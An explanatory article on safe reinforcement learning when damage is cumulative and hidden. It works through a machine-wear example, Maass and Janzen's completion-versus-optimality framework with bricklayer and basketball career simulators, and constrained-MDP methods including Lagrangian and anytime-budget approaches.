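# Safe reinforcement learning when damage is cumulative and hidden

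## Reinforcement learning and damage that builds up

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. This is difficult when an action earns reward now but also adds damage that the agent cannot observe and that matters only much later. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician dosing a long-term medicine, an engineer scheduling heavy use of a part that wears, and a worker spreading physical effort over a career of decades. In each case, the action that earns the most today makes the whole undertaking end sooner.

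### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent picks an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state the agent receives. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random, for instance "run hard with probability one half". An episode is one run of the task. The horizon, H, is the number of steps an episode lasts if nothing ends it early, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

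The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. (A constrained MDP adds a separately measured cost that has to stay within a budget.)

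Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, so later rewards count less when γ is below 1. As a rule of thumb, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, suggests γ = 1 − 1/T for an agent expected to last about T steps, though γ can be 1 when the horizon is fixed and known. Maass and Janzen set γ to 1, so discounting does not cause the failures they report.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in that state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. The action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state, which is positive when the action does better than the policy's average.

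### A machine with twenty periods to run

Suppose a machine has a horizon of 20 periods. Running it hard earns 3 per period and adds 1 unit of damage, while running it gently earns 2 and adds no damage. The machine fails once damage reaches 5 units, and no repair is possible.

| Plan | Periods run | Return | Machine at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hard | 5 | 15 | failed |
| Always gentle | 20 | 40 | damage 0 |
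| Four hard, sixteen gentle | 20 | 44 | damage 4 |
| Four hard, fifteen gentle, then one hard | 20 | 45 | fails in the last period |

Running hard always gives the higher immediate reward, but doing it at every step gives by far the lowest return. A plan that leaves the machine working at the end can earn at most 44. The plan in the last row earns 1 more because the fifth unit of damage, which breaks the machine, comes too late to reduce the reward. An owner who wants to use the machine next year would call that a bad plan, but the return as defined here does not count the loss of the machine.

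Discounting can reverse the order of the first two plans. With γ = 0.8, which by Murphy's rule suits an agent that expects to last five steps, always running hard scores about 10.1 and always running gently scores about 9.9. Running hard for four periods and then gently for sixteen still beats both, at about 12.8. An agent free to choose any plan would wreck the machine in the first five periods only if γ were below 1/3, because only then is a reward of 3 now worth more than 2 now plus 3 one period later.

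### Working backwards with a known model

If the rules of the machine are known, dynamic programming finds the best policy by starting at the horizon and working back. In the last period hard running pays 3, gentle running pays 2 and nothing follows, so hard is best at any level of damage. Now step back one period and suppose damage stands at 4. Hard running pays 3 and ends the episode. Gentle running pays 2 and leaves one more period worth 3, which makes 5, so gentle wins. Each earlier period repeats the same comparison, reward now plus the value of the state that follows, using values that the previous step has already worked out. This recursion is the Bellman equation:

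V(state) = the maximum over actions of [reward + expected V(next state)]

It has a simple solution for the machine. With n periods left and w units of damage still to go before failure, the best attainable return is 2n + min(n, w). Every period yields at least 2, each hard period adds 1, and the hard period that breaks the machine has to come last. At the start, n = 20 and w = 5, which gives the 45 in the table.

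The calculation also shows how one hard period affects later reward. At the start, with no damage, hard and gentle running both have a value of 45, because the extra 1 earned by running hard is lost later. At damage 4 with sixteen periods left, hard running has a value of 3 and gentle running a value of 33. The immediate reward for running hard is 3 in both situations, and the damage counter accounts for the whole difference between them.

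Dynamic programming needs the full model and access to the true state. Maass and Janzen have both because they wrote the simulators, one of a bricklayer's 49-year career and one of a 20-season basketball career. For the bricklayer, they worked backwards over a grid of damage, age and a second hidden quantity that starts at 1 and falls as tissue is lost. The grid had roughly half a million points, and one processor solved it in under two hours. Adding a third hidden quantity at the same resolution would make the grid about a hundred times larger, which is one reason people use learning methods instead.

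### Learning from sampled episodes

Policy gradient methods do without a model. The agent plays episodes with its current policy, and an update then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the update with γ = 1 is

θ ← θ + η · Σ G_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here θ are the adjustable numbers of the policy π, η is a small step size, and G_t is the reward collected from step t to the end of the episode. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and G_t scales the update.

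In an episode where the agent always runs hard, the five actions receive G values of 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3. All are positive, so this episode makes hard running more likely, even though it broke the machine in a quarter of the available time. The last action, which broke the machine, is reinforced least. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the agent could have expected anyway. If the current policy averages 25, the first hard period scores 15 − 25 = −10 and becomes less likely. Even then, there is no way to tell from the episode which of the five hard periods was the mistake. Each added one unit of damage, and working out how much blame each earlier action deserves is the credit assignment problem.

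The common modern version is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced to get several updates out of each batch of episodes without wrecking the policy. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

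min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clipping holds r inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose hard running had probability 0.50 and looks advantageous. Raising it to 0.60 improves the objective, and raising it further brings no extra gain in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large changes.

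The clip restrains how much the policy changes in one round of updating, but not how far it moves over many rounds. If each round multiplies a probability of 0.50 by 1.2, it rises to 0.60, 0.72 and 0.86, and can reach 1 in the fourth round. Maass and Janzen train for a million steps in batches of 2,048, so four rounds are a very small part of training.

A third approach, Dyna, combines planning and learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes three operations that Richard Sutton's original 1990 design performs at every real step: the agent learns directly from what just happened, uses the same event to improve a model of the environment, and then learns from several simulated events drawn from the model. The learning rule treats the simulated events "as if they had actually occurred" (*Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized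 Sweeping*, 2012).

Dyna can learn from less real experience than methods without a model. In one maze task in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996), it needed 62,000 steps of experience, while Q-learning, a standard model-free method, needed 531,000, but Dyna used about six times as much computation. Dyna's model may also be wrong. If a Dyna agent has no damage counter and has run the machine hard four times without a failure, its model contains no failures. It therefore predicts 3 per period indefinitely, or 60 over the full horizon, and every simulated update strengthens its preference for running the machine hard. Maass and Janzen avoid this problem by giving their Dyna agent the exact simulator as its model. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also gives the agent a better model than an engineer with a real machine could provide.

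### Hiding the damage counter

If the counter is hidden, the agent can run the machine hard for four periods, earn 3 in each, and find it running exactly as before each time. On this evidence, running hard earns 1 more per period than running gently and has no downside. The machine looks the same before the fifth period, but running it hard again forfeits 30 units of return.

This situation is called partial observability, and the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Murphy points out that a policy that reacts only to the current observation is then generally suboptimal, because several different states can produce the same observation. The ideal remedy is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most problems of any size. A substitute that takes less computation is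 to give the policy its last few observations, but this fails when the relevant event happened earlier. A recurrent network is more powerful because it carries a running summary of the past. For the machine, a tally of past hard periods would be enough, whereas a window covering the last three periods would miss any earlier ones.

Policy gradient can still work when damage is hidden, as the example also shows. A memoryless agent might start by tossing a coin each period to choose between gentle and hard running. It would earn about 25 per episode on average, and the machine would survive all twenty periods in only about six episodes in a thousand, so the agent would get very little data from late periods. But over many episodes, the average return is about 27 after a gentle first period and about 23 after a hard one. The average update therefore pushes the agent towards gentle running, even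 though its observations never show that failure is approaching.

Without a counter, a memory or a clock, this agent cannot stop at four. Its best policy is to run hard at random, in about one period in eight. This policy earns 41.8 on average, compared with 40 for always running gently, but it breaks about one machine in ten.

The agents in Maass and Janzen's experiments cannot observe their damage directly, and the pain-like signal they receive instead becomes informative only once damage passes 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the bricklayer simulation, agents trained with PPO reached the end of their careers at a damage level of 0.16, below that threshold. A rule about the recent mix of work ended those careers, and the agents' observations also left out the record of that mix.

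### Seeing, learning the limit, and undoing

Three questions about the machine are easy to confuse. One is whether the agent can see the damage. It may not need to, because an agent with a clock but no counter can earn the full 44 by running hard in periods 1 to 4 and gently afterwards.

But to settle on that plan, the agent has to know that the limit is 5. After four hard periods, an agent with a perfect damage counter but no information about the limit knows that the machine survives 4 units of damage, but not whether it would survive 5 or 50. It can learn the limit only from a failure. In a simulator, breaking one machine is enough if all machines are alike. If the limit varies from machine to machine, the agent needs many failures to learn how it varies. For an owner with only one real machine, the failure that reveals the limit also ends the operation.

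It also matters whether the agent can undo a mistake. Gentle running neither adds nor removes damage here, so an agent that learns the limit after four careless periods cannot run hard again without reaching 5. If each gentle period instead repaired one unit, the machine could take twelve hard periods and eight gentle ones without reaching 5, for a return of 52. Early carelessness would then matter little, because a few gentle periods would reverse the damage. Failure is permanent under either rule. It is the simplest case of a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes.

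Training in a simulator makes this last question less clear because every episode begins with a new machine, so the learner can recover from a failure even when the machine cannot. Throughout training, Maass and Janzen's agents could ruin as many simulated careers as fit within a million steps and begin each new one undamaged.

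## What makes damage cumulative, hidden and late

The machine with twenty periods is a small member of a class of problems that Maass and Janzen define. Every problem in the class lasts at most H steps and has two hidden quantities between 0 and 1. One is the damage D. The other is a preservation variable M, which starts at 1 and falls as tissue or material wears away. Each action adds to the damage:

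D_{t+1} = D_t + f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state, a_t is the action, and f is the new damage. An episode can end before step H because damage crosses a threshold, which may depend on the rest of the state, or because the agent breaks a rule about the mix of work it must do.

### Three assumptions and five features

Maass and Janzen assume that damage never falls, so f is never negative. They also assume that the greedy action, the one with the highest reward at the current step, always adds damage. Finally, they assume that the ending is implicit. An agent that always takes the greedy action is certain to end early, but it receives no running cost and discovers the limit only by reaching it.

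The machine with a hidden damage counter meets all three assumptions. Maass and Janzen call a problem "horizon-mismatched" when greedy play ends before H, as it does for this machine.

Their two simulated careers share five further features:

- (a) Hidden damage. The agent observes neither D nor M. It receives a proxy signal S = g(D), comparable to pain.
- (b) A dominant activity. One activity has both the highest pay and the highest hazard, and the others pay less and do less damage.
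- (c) A work-share rule. The episode ends if the dominant activity's average share of the agent's time over the last W steps falls below a threshold: (1/W) Σ s_dom < α.
- (d) Falling capacity. A factor that depends on D and S multiplies the reward. It equals 1 until damage passes a level D_clin and falls after that.
- (e) Self-amplifying loss. Once M is below 0.6, it falls faster, at a rate multiplied by 1 + 3(0.6 − M). Without this feature, Maass and Janzen report, the greedy policy and the dynamic-programming reference end careers of equal length with similar values of M.

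They call the problem an MDP, which is correct if the state includes the recent work shares as well as D and M, because the work-share rule depends on those shares. The agent sees only part of this state, so it faces a POMDP.

Under the assumption about endings, a greedy agent's episode is certain to end early. The work-share rule can't cause this, because it ends a career for too little of the damaging work, and a greedy agent does only that work. Damage itself must therefore end the episode. Maass and Janzen mention a capacity check among the simulators' endings but give no threshold for it, so it is unclear from their formulas whether the bricklayer simulation meets the assumption. The PPO-trained agents lost their careers because they did too little of the best-paid work, not because damage had crossed a limit.

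### Completion and optimality

A policy with a low return may have ended early, or it may have lasted to the horizon and earned little on the way. Maass and Janzen separate the two. A policy achieves completion if its probability of triggering an ending before step H is zero. A policy that completes also achieves optimality if its expected return from the start equals that of the dynamic-programming reference:

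V^π(s_0) = V^{π*}(s_0)

The reference policy π* chooses from the same actions as the learner. If the experimenter fixes the work shares so that the learner learns only effort, the shares are fixed for π* too. Optimality is undefined for a policy that does not finish.

This gives three outcomes, which Maass and Janzen rank from worst to best: (A) the policy fails to complete, (B) it completes but earns less than the reference, and (C) it completes and matches the reference.

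In the machine example, always running hard is outcome A. Always running gently is outcome B and earns 40, compared with the reference's 45. Running hard four times and then gently to the end earns 44, so it is also B. The plan that breaks the machine in the twentieth period is C, because the definition only excludes endings before the horizon.

The ranking can also differ from the order by return. The memoryless agent averages 41.8 but breaks some of its machines, so it counts as outcome A and ranks below the always-gentle policy, whose return is 40. That order seems right for a patient or a worker, who has only one body, but it may not be right for someone who owns a hundred cheap machines.

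Exact equality with the reference is a strict test, so Maass and Janzen measure how far below the reference M ends under the learned policy. That gap may not be a good measure of lost return.

### A bricklayer and a basketball player

The bricklayer's career runs from age 16 to 65 in 49 yearly steps. Each year the agent divides its time among seven activities and chooses an effort between 0 and 1 for each. Maass and Janzen give every activity a performance score, which determines pay, and a hazard score, which determines damage.

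| Activity | Performance | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Block laying | 105 | 90 |
| Scaffold work | 85 | 55 |
| Cutting and grinding | 65 | 35 |
| Pointing and finishing | 62 | 25 |
| Mortar mixing | 60 | 50 |
| Coordination | 45 | 5 |
| Light repair | 32 | 10 |

Compared with block laying, the dominant activity, pointing and finishing pays 59% as much at 28% of the hazard, and coordination pays 43% as much at under 6% of the hazard. An agent trying to limit damage therefore has good reason to do less block laying, but its career ends if it spends less than 15% of its time on block laying, averaged over five years.

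The basketball career is that of an NBA power forward and lasts 20 seasons, ending at age 38. The dominant activity is post play, the physical work near the basket, with a performance score of 110 and a hazard of 90. Perimeter play has the next-highest performance score, 75, and half the hazard. The other four activities are full practice, skill training, strength work, and rest with rehabilitation. The team releases the player if post play averages less than 12% of his time over three seasons.

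Maass and Janzen tuned the constants to published group data, not to individual careers. They set the bricklayer's damage rate so that a worker who never eases off finishes near D = 0.75, citing studies of knee osteoarthritis in manual workers. They took the constants of the proxy signal from measurements of pressure-pain thresholds in patients with painful knees. For the basketball player, they used the sports-medicine literature, including a 17-year overview of NBA injuries.

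One of these anchors looks uncertain. As M falls, the same work does more damage because stress is multiplied by m(M) = 1/(0.45 + 0.55M). Maass and Janzen say this matches a 55% reduction in the knee's contact area, which they attribute to a 1986 study by Baratz and colleagues. *The biomechanical role of meniscal allograft transplantation and preliminary in-vivo kinematic evaluation* puts the loss of contact area at up to 75%, and reports that Baratz and colleagues found that contact pressure rose by as much as 110%. When M is 0, the factor is 2.2, which is close to the 2.1 implied by a 110% rise in pressure, but a 75% loss of area would give a factor of 4.

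The two careers also share a simulation engine, including its damage amplification and its link between damage and capacity. A result that appears in both holds across different activities, horizons and constants, but a mistake in the engine would affect both careers. Maass and Janzen list this among their limitations.

### The damage formula, and a conflict with the first assumption

The bricklayer's damage changes each year by

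D_{t+1} = D_t + 0.083 · load · b(BMI) · m(M)^1.3 − r(age)

with the result held between 0 and 1. The load is 0.3525 times the sum of share × effort × hazard over the seven activities, where a hazard of 90 enters as 0.9. Maass and Janzen print 0.355, but the weights they list for stress, strain and shear add up to 0.3525. All three components are fixed multiples of the same hazard score, so they carry no more information than that one number. The multiplier b is 1 up to a body-mass index of 22 and rises by 0.07 for each point above it.

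The last term is recovery:

r(age) = 0.015 · max(0, 1 − (age − 30)/50)

The recovery term is 0.0192 a year at age 16, 0.0150 at 30 and 0.0045 at 65. The formula subtracts this term, so damage can fall, which contradicts the assumption that f is never negative. Maass and Janzen write that both careers satisfy their assumptions, but the basketball formula also subtracts a recovery term.

Recovery can offset much of the damage from work. Suppose a worker with a body-mass index of 22 and M still at 1 spends all his time laying blocks at full effort. He adds 0.0263 of damage a year before recovery. At age 16, recovery cancels 73% of this, so his break-even effort, at which damage stops growing, is 73%. It falls to 57% at age 30 and 34% at age 50. Below the break-even effort, existing damage shrinks. A 28-year-old with D at 0.16 could erase all of it in about twelve years of complete rest without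 breaking the work-share rule, because the rule measures only time, not effort.

In this simulator, the worker can slowly reduce D, but M never recovers because its update only subtracts. The greedy action still adds damage on balance, by 0.0071 in the first year, so the assumption about greedy actions holds under these conditions.

### Pay and pain at three levels of damage

The bricklayer's reward for a year is

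reward = capacity(D, S) · Σ share · effort^0.6 · performance / highest performance

Because of the exponent, the last units of effort add less pay for the same load than the first ones. An effort of 0.2 earns 38% of full pay with 20% of the full load. But each extra unit of effort still raises this year's reward, so a greedy agent works at full effort.

The proxy signal and the capacity factor are

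S = 1 + 2.5 · D^1.8

capacity(D, S) = 1 if D ≤ 0.30, otherwise max(0, 1 − 1.5 · (D − 0.30) · S)

| Damage D | Signal S | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.72 | 0.48 |

The PPO-trained bricklayers' careers ended at an average damage of D = 0.16, when the agent was still earning full pay. Pay is still full at D = 0.30, but it falls by half by 0.50 and reaches zero at about 0.62.

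The formulas also give the age at which a worker first loses pay, which is when D passes 0.30. A worker who lays blocks full-time at full effort from age 16 reaches that point at about 39 if his body-mass index is 22, and at about 33 if it is 25. In either case, he works for well over a decade before damage reduces his reward.

Even after that, the immediate reward gives him no reason to change. The capacity factor multiplies the pay of every activity equally, so block laying at full effort still pays best that year. The gain from lighter work appears only in later years, when less damage leaves him with more capacity.

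The signal is small at low damage but still carries information, although Maass and Janzen describe it as uninformative there. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a standard POMDP in a way that allows for random observations, but the bricklayer's signal has no noise and rises steadily with D. Anyone with the formula could work out from a reading of 1.0923 that D is 0.16. The agent does not have the formula, so it would have to learn what a reading of 1.09 implies, and while D is below 0.30, no difference in pay helps it to do so. The signal would give no warning of the work-share rule at any level of damage, because that rule does not depend on D.

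### Is this just delayed reward?

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves the term "delayed reward" for rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode, while *MIRA* (2026) uses it whenever the consequences of an action show up in the reward several steps later. The bricklayer earns every year, so he has a delayed reward only under the second definition, which doesn't describe how the harm comes about.

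*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an example of a long delay without accumulation. The first action alone determines the return, so an algorithm that traces the return back to that action has solved the problem. On the machine, all five hard periods contribute equally to the failure, so there is no single action to trace it back to.

Anthracyclines, a widely used family of cancer drugs, can injure the heart. Ferrera, Fiorentini and colleagues (2023), in *Anthracyclines-Induced Cardiac Dysfunction*, report that the late form of this injury usually appears years after treatment, at a median of seven, and that physicians consider the chronic forms irreversible. *Chemotherapy Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes an interval after treatment in which the patient may have no symptoms and heart function may appear normal. The damage counts as cumulative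 because the risk depends on the total dose, although the late form looks like a single delayed penalty because it appears long after the last dosing decision.

Dosing is easier than the bricklayer's problem for two reasons. The clinician can add up the doses exactly, even when the state of the heart is unclear. Most of the harm also appears sooner. In a study of 2,625 patients that Ferrera and colleagues cite, 98% of the cases appeared within a year of the end of chemotherapy.

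### Sparse endings instead of sparse rewards

In a sparse-reward task, such as finding the exit of a maze, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, so random exploration rarely produces any reward to learn from. In a cumulative-damage problem, the agent receives a reward at every step, but that reward is misleading, and evidence about the damage limit is sparse.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, defined a close relative of this problem. One of their examples is a passenger in a self-driving car who puts up with rough driving for a while and then stops the ride. An unobserved cost c builds up over the episode, and at step h the episode ends with probability

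ρ(c_1 + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here b sets how tolerant the passenger is. If b is 5 and each rough manoeuvre adds a cost of 1, the chance that the passenger ends the ride is about 2% at the first manoeuvre, 27% at the fourth and 50% at the fifth. The car collects reward throughout but learns about the cost only from whether the ride continues, so it gets almost as little information about comfort as the maze agent gets about the exit.

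This model is more forgiving than the one Maass and Janzen define. The risk rises gradually, so some rides end after only a little rough driving, and these early endings provide information that the machine with its fixed limit never does. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for bad, and the action with the highest reward doesn't have to be the costly one.

### Wear and rare accidents

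A rare catastrophe has a small probability each time the agent takes a risk. If a reckless worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident each year, about 5% of 49-year careers end in one. Under cumulative damage, an agent that keeps choosing the harmful action always reaches the damage limit. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026), a later study of agents that each have only one body, compares wearing out to an event with "probability near one rather than near zero".

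In a simulator, a learner sees failure from wear in every reckless episode, whereas it may go through thousands of them without seeing a rare accident. An agent with only one life does not have this advantage. Maass also gives each body its own hidden resistance to wear and divides the yearly loss by it, so the same work schedule may ruin one body and leave another sound. Earlier failures in other bodies are therefore weak evidence of the current body's limit.

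Anthracyclines are also a hard case, because chance and accumulation both matter. According to the figures that Ferrera and colleagues collect, 3–5% of patients develop impaired function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, at a cumulative doxorubicin dose of 400 mg/m². This rises to 7–26% at 550 mg/m² and 18–48% at 700 mg/m². Many patients avoid the injury even at the highest of these doses, as most reckless workers avoid a rare accident. But unlike an accident with a fixed yearly risk, the risk of the next dose depends on all the doses before it. The passenger model, in which an accumulated total sets a probability, describes this better than the machine's fixed limit does.

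### Other kinds of hidden state

Cumulative-damage problems with a hidden counter are a subset of partially observable problems, most of which involve no cumulative damage. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), for example, a robot cannot observe how much strength remains in each of its joints, so it has to estimate their condition and adapt to it. That strength stays fixed during an episode or changes when the experimenter injects a fault, and the robot's own actions do not wear the joints out.

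*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) models a machine whose condition stays the same or gets worse until it fails. Maintenance staff then replace the broken part within one production cycle, which makes the machine as good as new. Wear accumulates, but a failure only interrupts production, so the operator can weigh the cost of a failure against the extra output gained by risking one.

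Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, built two borderline test problems. In the medical one, the agent sees a patient's health at each step and chooses no treatment, mild treatment or aggressive treatment. Aggressive treatment has the largest immediate effect, but it also raises two hidden quantities, toxicity and resistance. Toxicity lowers later health, and resistance weakens later treatment. This closely matches the bricklayer's problem, except that both hidden quantities decay with time, so a pause in treatment lets the patient recover. Toxicity also begins to show in the patient's health while there is still time to change course.

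In the maintenance problem, the agent sees only whether a machine is healthy or degraded and decides whether to run or repair it. Hidden wear builds up with use, making breakdowns more likely and repairs less effective, and each repair removes only part of it. A run of breakdowns is therefore evidence of wear that an agent with some memory can use. If the agent could not repair the machine, and a rule scrapped it at a certain level of wear, the outcome would be irreversible. If wear below that level also had no effect on breakdowns, the agent would have no warning before the machine was scrapped.

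## Constrained MDPs and what they assume the agent can see

The usual way to add a safety limit to reinforcement learning is to measure harm separately from reward. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), each step produces a reward r and a cost c, and the agent must keep its total cost within a budget B. The framework goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The cost could measure wear, and Kushwaha and colleagues give "a measure of damage/risk" as one example of a cost. The agent would then need a reading of the damage at every step, but it gets none in the problems that Maass and Janzen define.

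### Maximising return within a budget

With γ = 1 and a horizon of H steps, the agent's problem is

maximise J(π) = E[r_1 + … + r_H] subject to J_C(π) = E[c_1 + … + c_H] ≤ B

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy π produces.

Suppose a worker has a career of 49 years and a cost budget of 2.5. A year of heavy work has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1, while a year of light work has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.02. Heavy work throughout gives a return of 49 at a cost of 4.9, nearly twice the budget. Light work throughout gives a return of 29.4 at a cost of 0.98, which leaves 1.52 of the budget unused. Replacing a light year with a heavy one adds 0.4 to the return and 0.08 to the cost, so the unused budget allows exactly 19 replacements. The best plan therefore has 19 heavy years (39% of the career) and 30 light ones, for a return of 37.

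### Putting a price on cost

Many CMDP methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging the agent a price, λ, for each unit of cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − B)

Return and cost are sums over the same steps, so they combine into one:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ (r_t − λ · c_t)] + λ · B

The policy does not affect the last term, so for a fixed λ the agent can treat r − λc as its reward and use any standard method, including PPO.

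After the penalty, a heavy year is worth 1 − 0.1λ and a light year 0.6 − 0.02λ. Both equal 0.5 at λ = 5. The agent should always choose heavy work when λ is below 5 and never choose it when λ is above 5.

To choose the multiplier λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at that λ. For a policy within the budget, the term after J(π) is zero or positive, so g(λ) is at least the best return available within the budget. The minimum of g is the tightest of these upper bounds. For the worker, g(λ) is 49 − 2.4λ up to λ = 5 and 29.4 + 1.52λ beyond it. Its minimum, at λ = 5, is 37, which equals the return of the best plan.

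The slope of g is B − J_C(π), where π is the best policy at the current price. Moving downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − B))

with a step size α. The price rises after overspending and falls after underspending.

With α = 0.5 and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0, the agent at first chooses heavy work every year and exceeds the limit by 2.4. The multiplier rises by 1.2 a round and reaches 6 after five rounds. The agent then switches to light work and stays 1.52 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.76 a round until it is below 5 again. It then keeps moving up and down around 5. Over many rounds, 39% of the policies consist entirely of heavy work and 61% entirely of light work. The average of these policies matches the best plan, but no single policy does.

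PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with this update. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead searches near the current policy for a better one whose estimated cost stays within the budget. Both methods learn from the costs in the agent's episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) lists no theoretical guarantee of safety or optimality for either method. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) attributes poor safety in methods like CPO to errors in their cost estimates.

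### An average can hide a broken budget

The worker can do 39% heavy work in several ways.

| Policy | Average return | Average cost | Careers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan: 19 heavy years, 30 light | 37 | 2.5 | none |
| Lottery every year, heavy with probability 19/49 | 37 | 2.5 | about 44% |
| One lottery at the start, for the whole career | 37 | 2.5 | 39% |

The yearly lottery goes over budget most often, but usually by a small amount, and the cost exceeds 3 in only about 3% of careers. Overruns are larger under the single lottery, where every career that goes over budget ends at a cost of 4.9. All three policies are optimal solutions of the CMDP.

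Linear programming, which solves small problems with a known model exactly, shows why. Its variables are the average numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The worker's problem has only two, x heavy years and y light years, with x + y = 49 and 0.1x + 0.02y ≤ 2.5. The solution is x = 19 and y = 30, and any policy with those averages solves the problem. An agent with no memory and no clock can reach them only through the yearly lottery. Kushwaha and colleagues connect the need for random policies with problems that have several constraints, but this agent needs a random policy even with one.

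A limit that holds on average doesn't protect any particular worker. Stricter versions of the constraint apply to every episode:

- Expected: E[c_1 + … + c_H] ≤ B
- Almost sure: P(c_1 + … + c_H ≤ B) = 1
- Anytime: P(c_1 + … + c_t ≤ B for every t up to H) = 1

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, and an almost-sure constraint is the same as an anytime one. They differ when damage can heal. Suppose the worker can also rest, and each year of rest pays nothing and lowers the total by 0.1. He could do heavy work for 37 years, reach a total of 3.7, and then rest for 12 years to finish at 2.5. This satisfies the almost-sure constraint but breaks the anytime one in year 26. If a joint fails at 2.5, only the anytime constraint prevents the failure. The distinction also matters for the bricklayer, whose damage can heal in Maass and Janzen's formulas.

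Requiring completion is also a strict constraint, since it allows no chance of an early ending. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove that the best policy under an expected constraint can exceed an anytime limit by any amount. They also prove that if an engineer tightens the expected budget until the policy is safe, that policy may get arbitrarily less reward than the best safe one.

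Wachi and colleagues point out that strict constraints usually lower the return, although they don't lower it for the worker's fixed plan. Expected constraints remain the standard in 2026. Kushwaha and colleagues largely assume them in their April survey because the theory for them is the most developed. They write that many algorithms rely on an external component, such as a shield, for limits that must hold at every step.

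### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent that has to stay within a budget in every episode needs to know how much of it is left. Castellano, Min and colleagues show this with a small problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021). Going left earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the agent may do at most 5 units of damage, it should go left five times and then right.

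A policy that depends only on the current state cannot change with the number of times the agent has already gone left. The only such policy that never exceeds 5 damage goes right immediately and earns nothing. If the budget of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best such policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding a counter K, the remaining budget, to the state. It starts at B and changes by

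K_{t+1} = K_t − d_{t+1}

where d is 1 if the step did damage and 0 if it did not. The agent breaks the constraint if it takes damage when K is already 0. Once K is part of the state, the agent needs no other memory: no policy with access to the full history can earn more without breaking the constraint.

The next step is a barrier function over states, remaining budgets and actions. It is 0 if the agent can still be certain of staying within the budget after taking the action, and minus infinity if it cannot. Adding the barrier to the ordinary value of an action rules out every unsafe choice. Extra budget never makes a safe action unsafe, so a single number can replace the barrier for each state and action. This is the minimal budget k*, which satisfies

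k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

Suppose the owner of the twenty-period machine can accept a rush job that needs two hard periods in a row and cannot be interrupted. The calculation starts with every k* at 0. The first pass raises k* to 1 for every hard period, including both periods of the job. The second pass raises k* to 2 for the job's first period, because another hard period has to follow. For gentle running, k* stays at 0. The machine survives 4 units of damage, so after three hard periods the owner can run it hard once more but cannot accept the job.

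This calculation depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are, so it needs relatively little data. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and μ the probability of the rarest possible outcome, then

N ≥ (1/μ) · log(2S²A/δ)

samples of each action in each state are enough, with a probability of error of at most δ. For ten states, two actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 samples. The agent must be able to try every action from every state, however, which usually means that it needs a simulator.

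McMahan and Zhu extend the counter to costs of any size, including negative ones. Their method starts with the initial state and a total cost of 0. It permits only actions whose highest possible cost keeps the total within the budget, and adds each resulting pair of state and total to the model. The result is an ordinary MDP whose best policy also solves the original constrained problem. That policy doesn't have to be random, because wherever a random policy mixes several actions, always taking the best of them yields at least as much reward and remains safe.

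An agent that checks only the next cost can still reach a state where no action is permitted. If the worker begins with 20 heavy years, each one passes the check. He then has 0.5 left for 29 more years, but even light work uses that up in 25, so he has no permitted action in the last four. Working backwards from the horizon rules out this plan for that reason.

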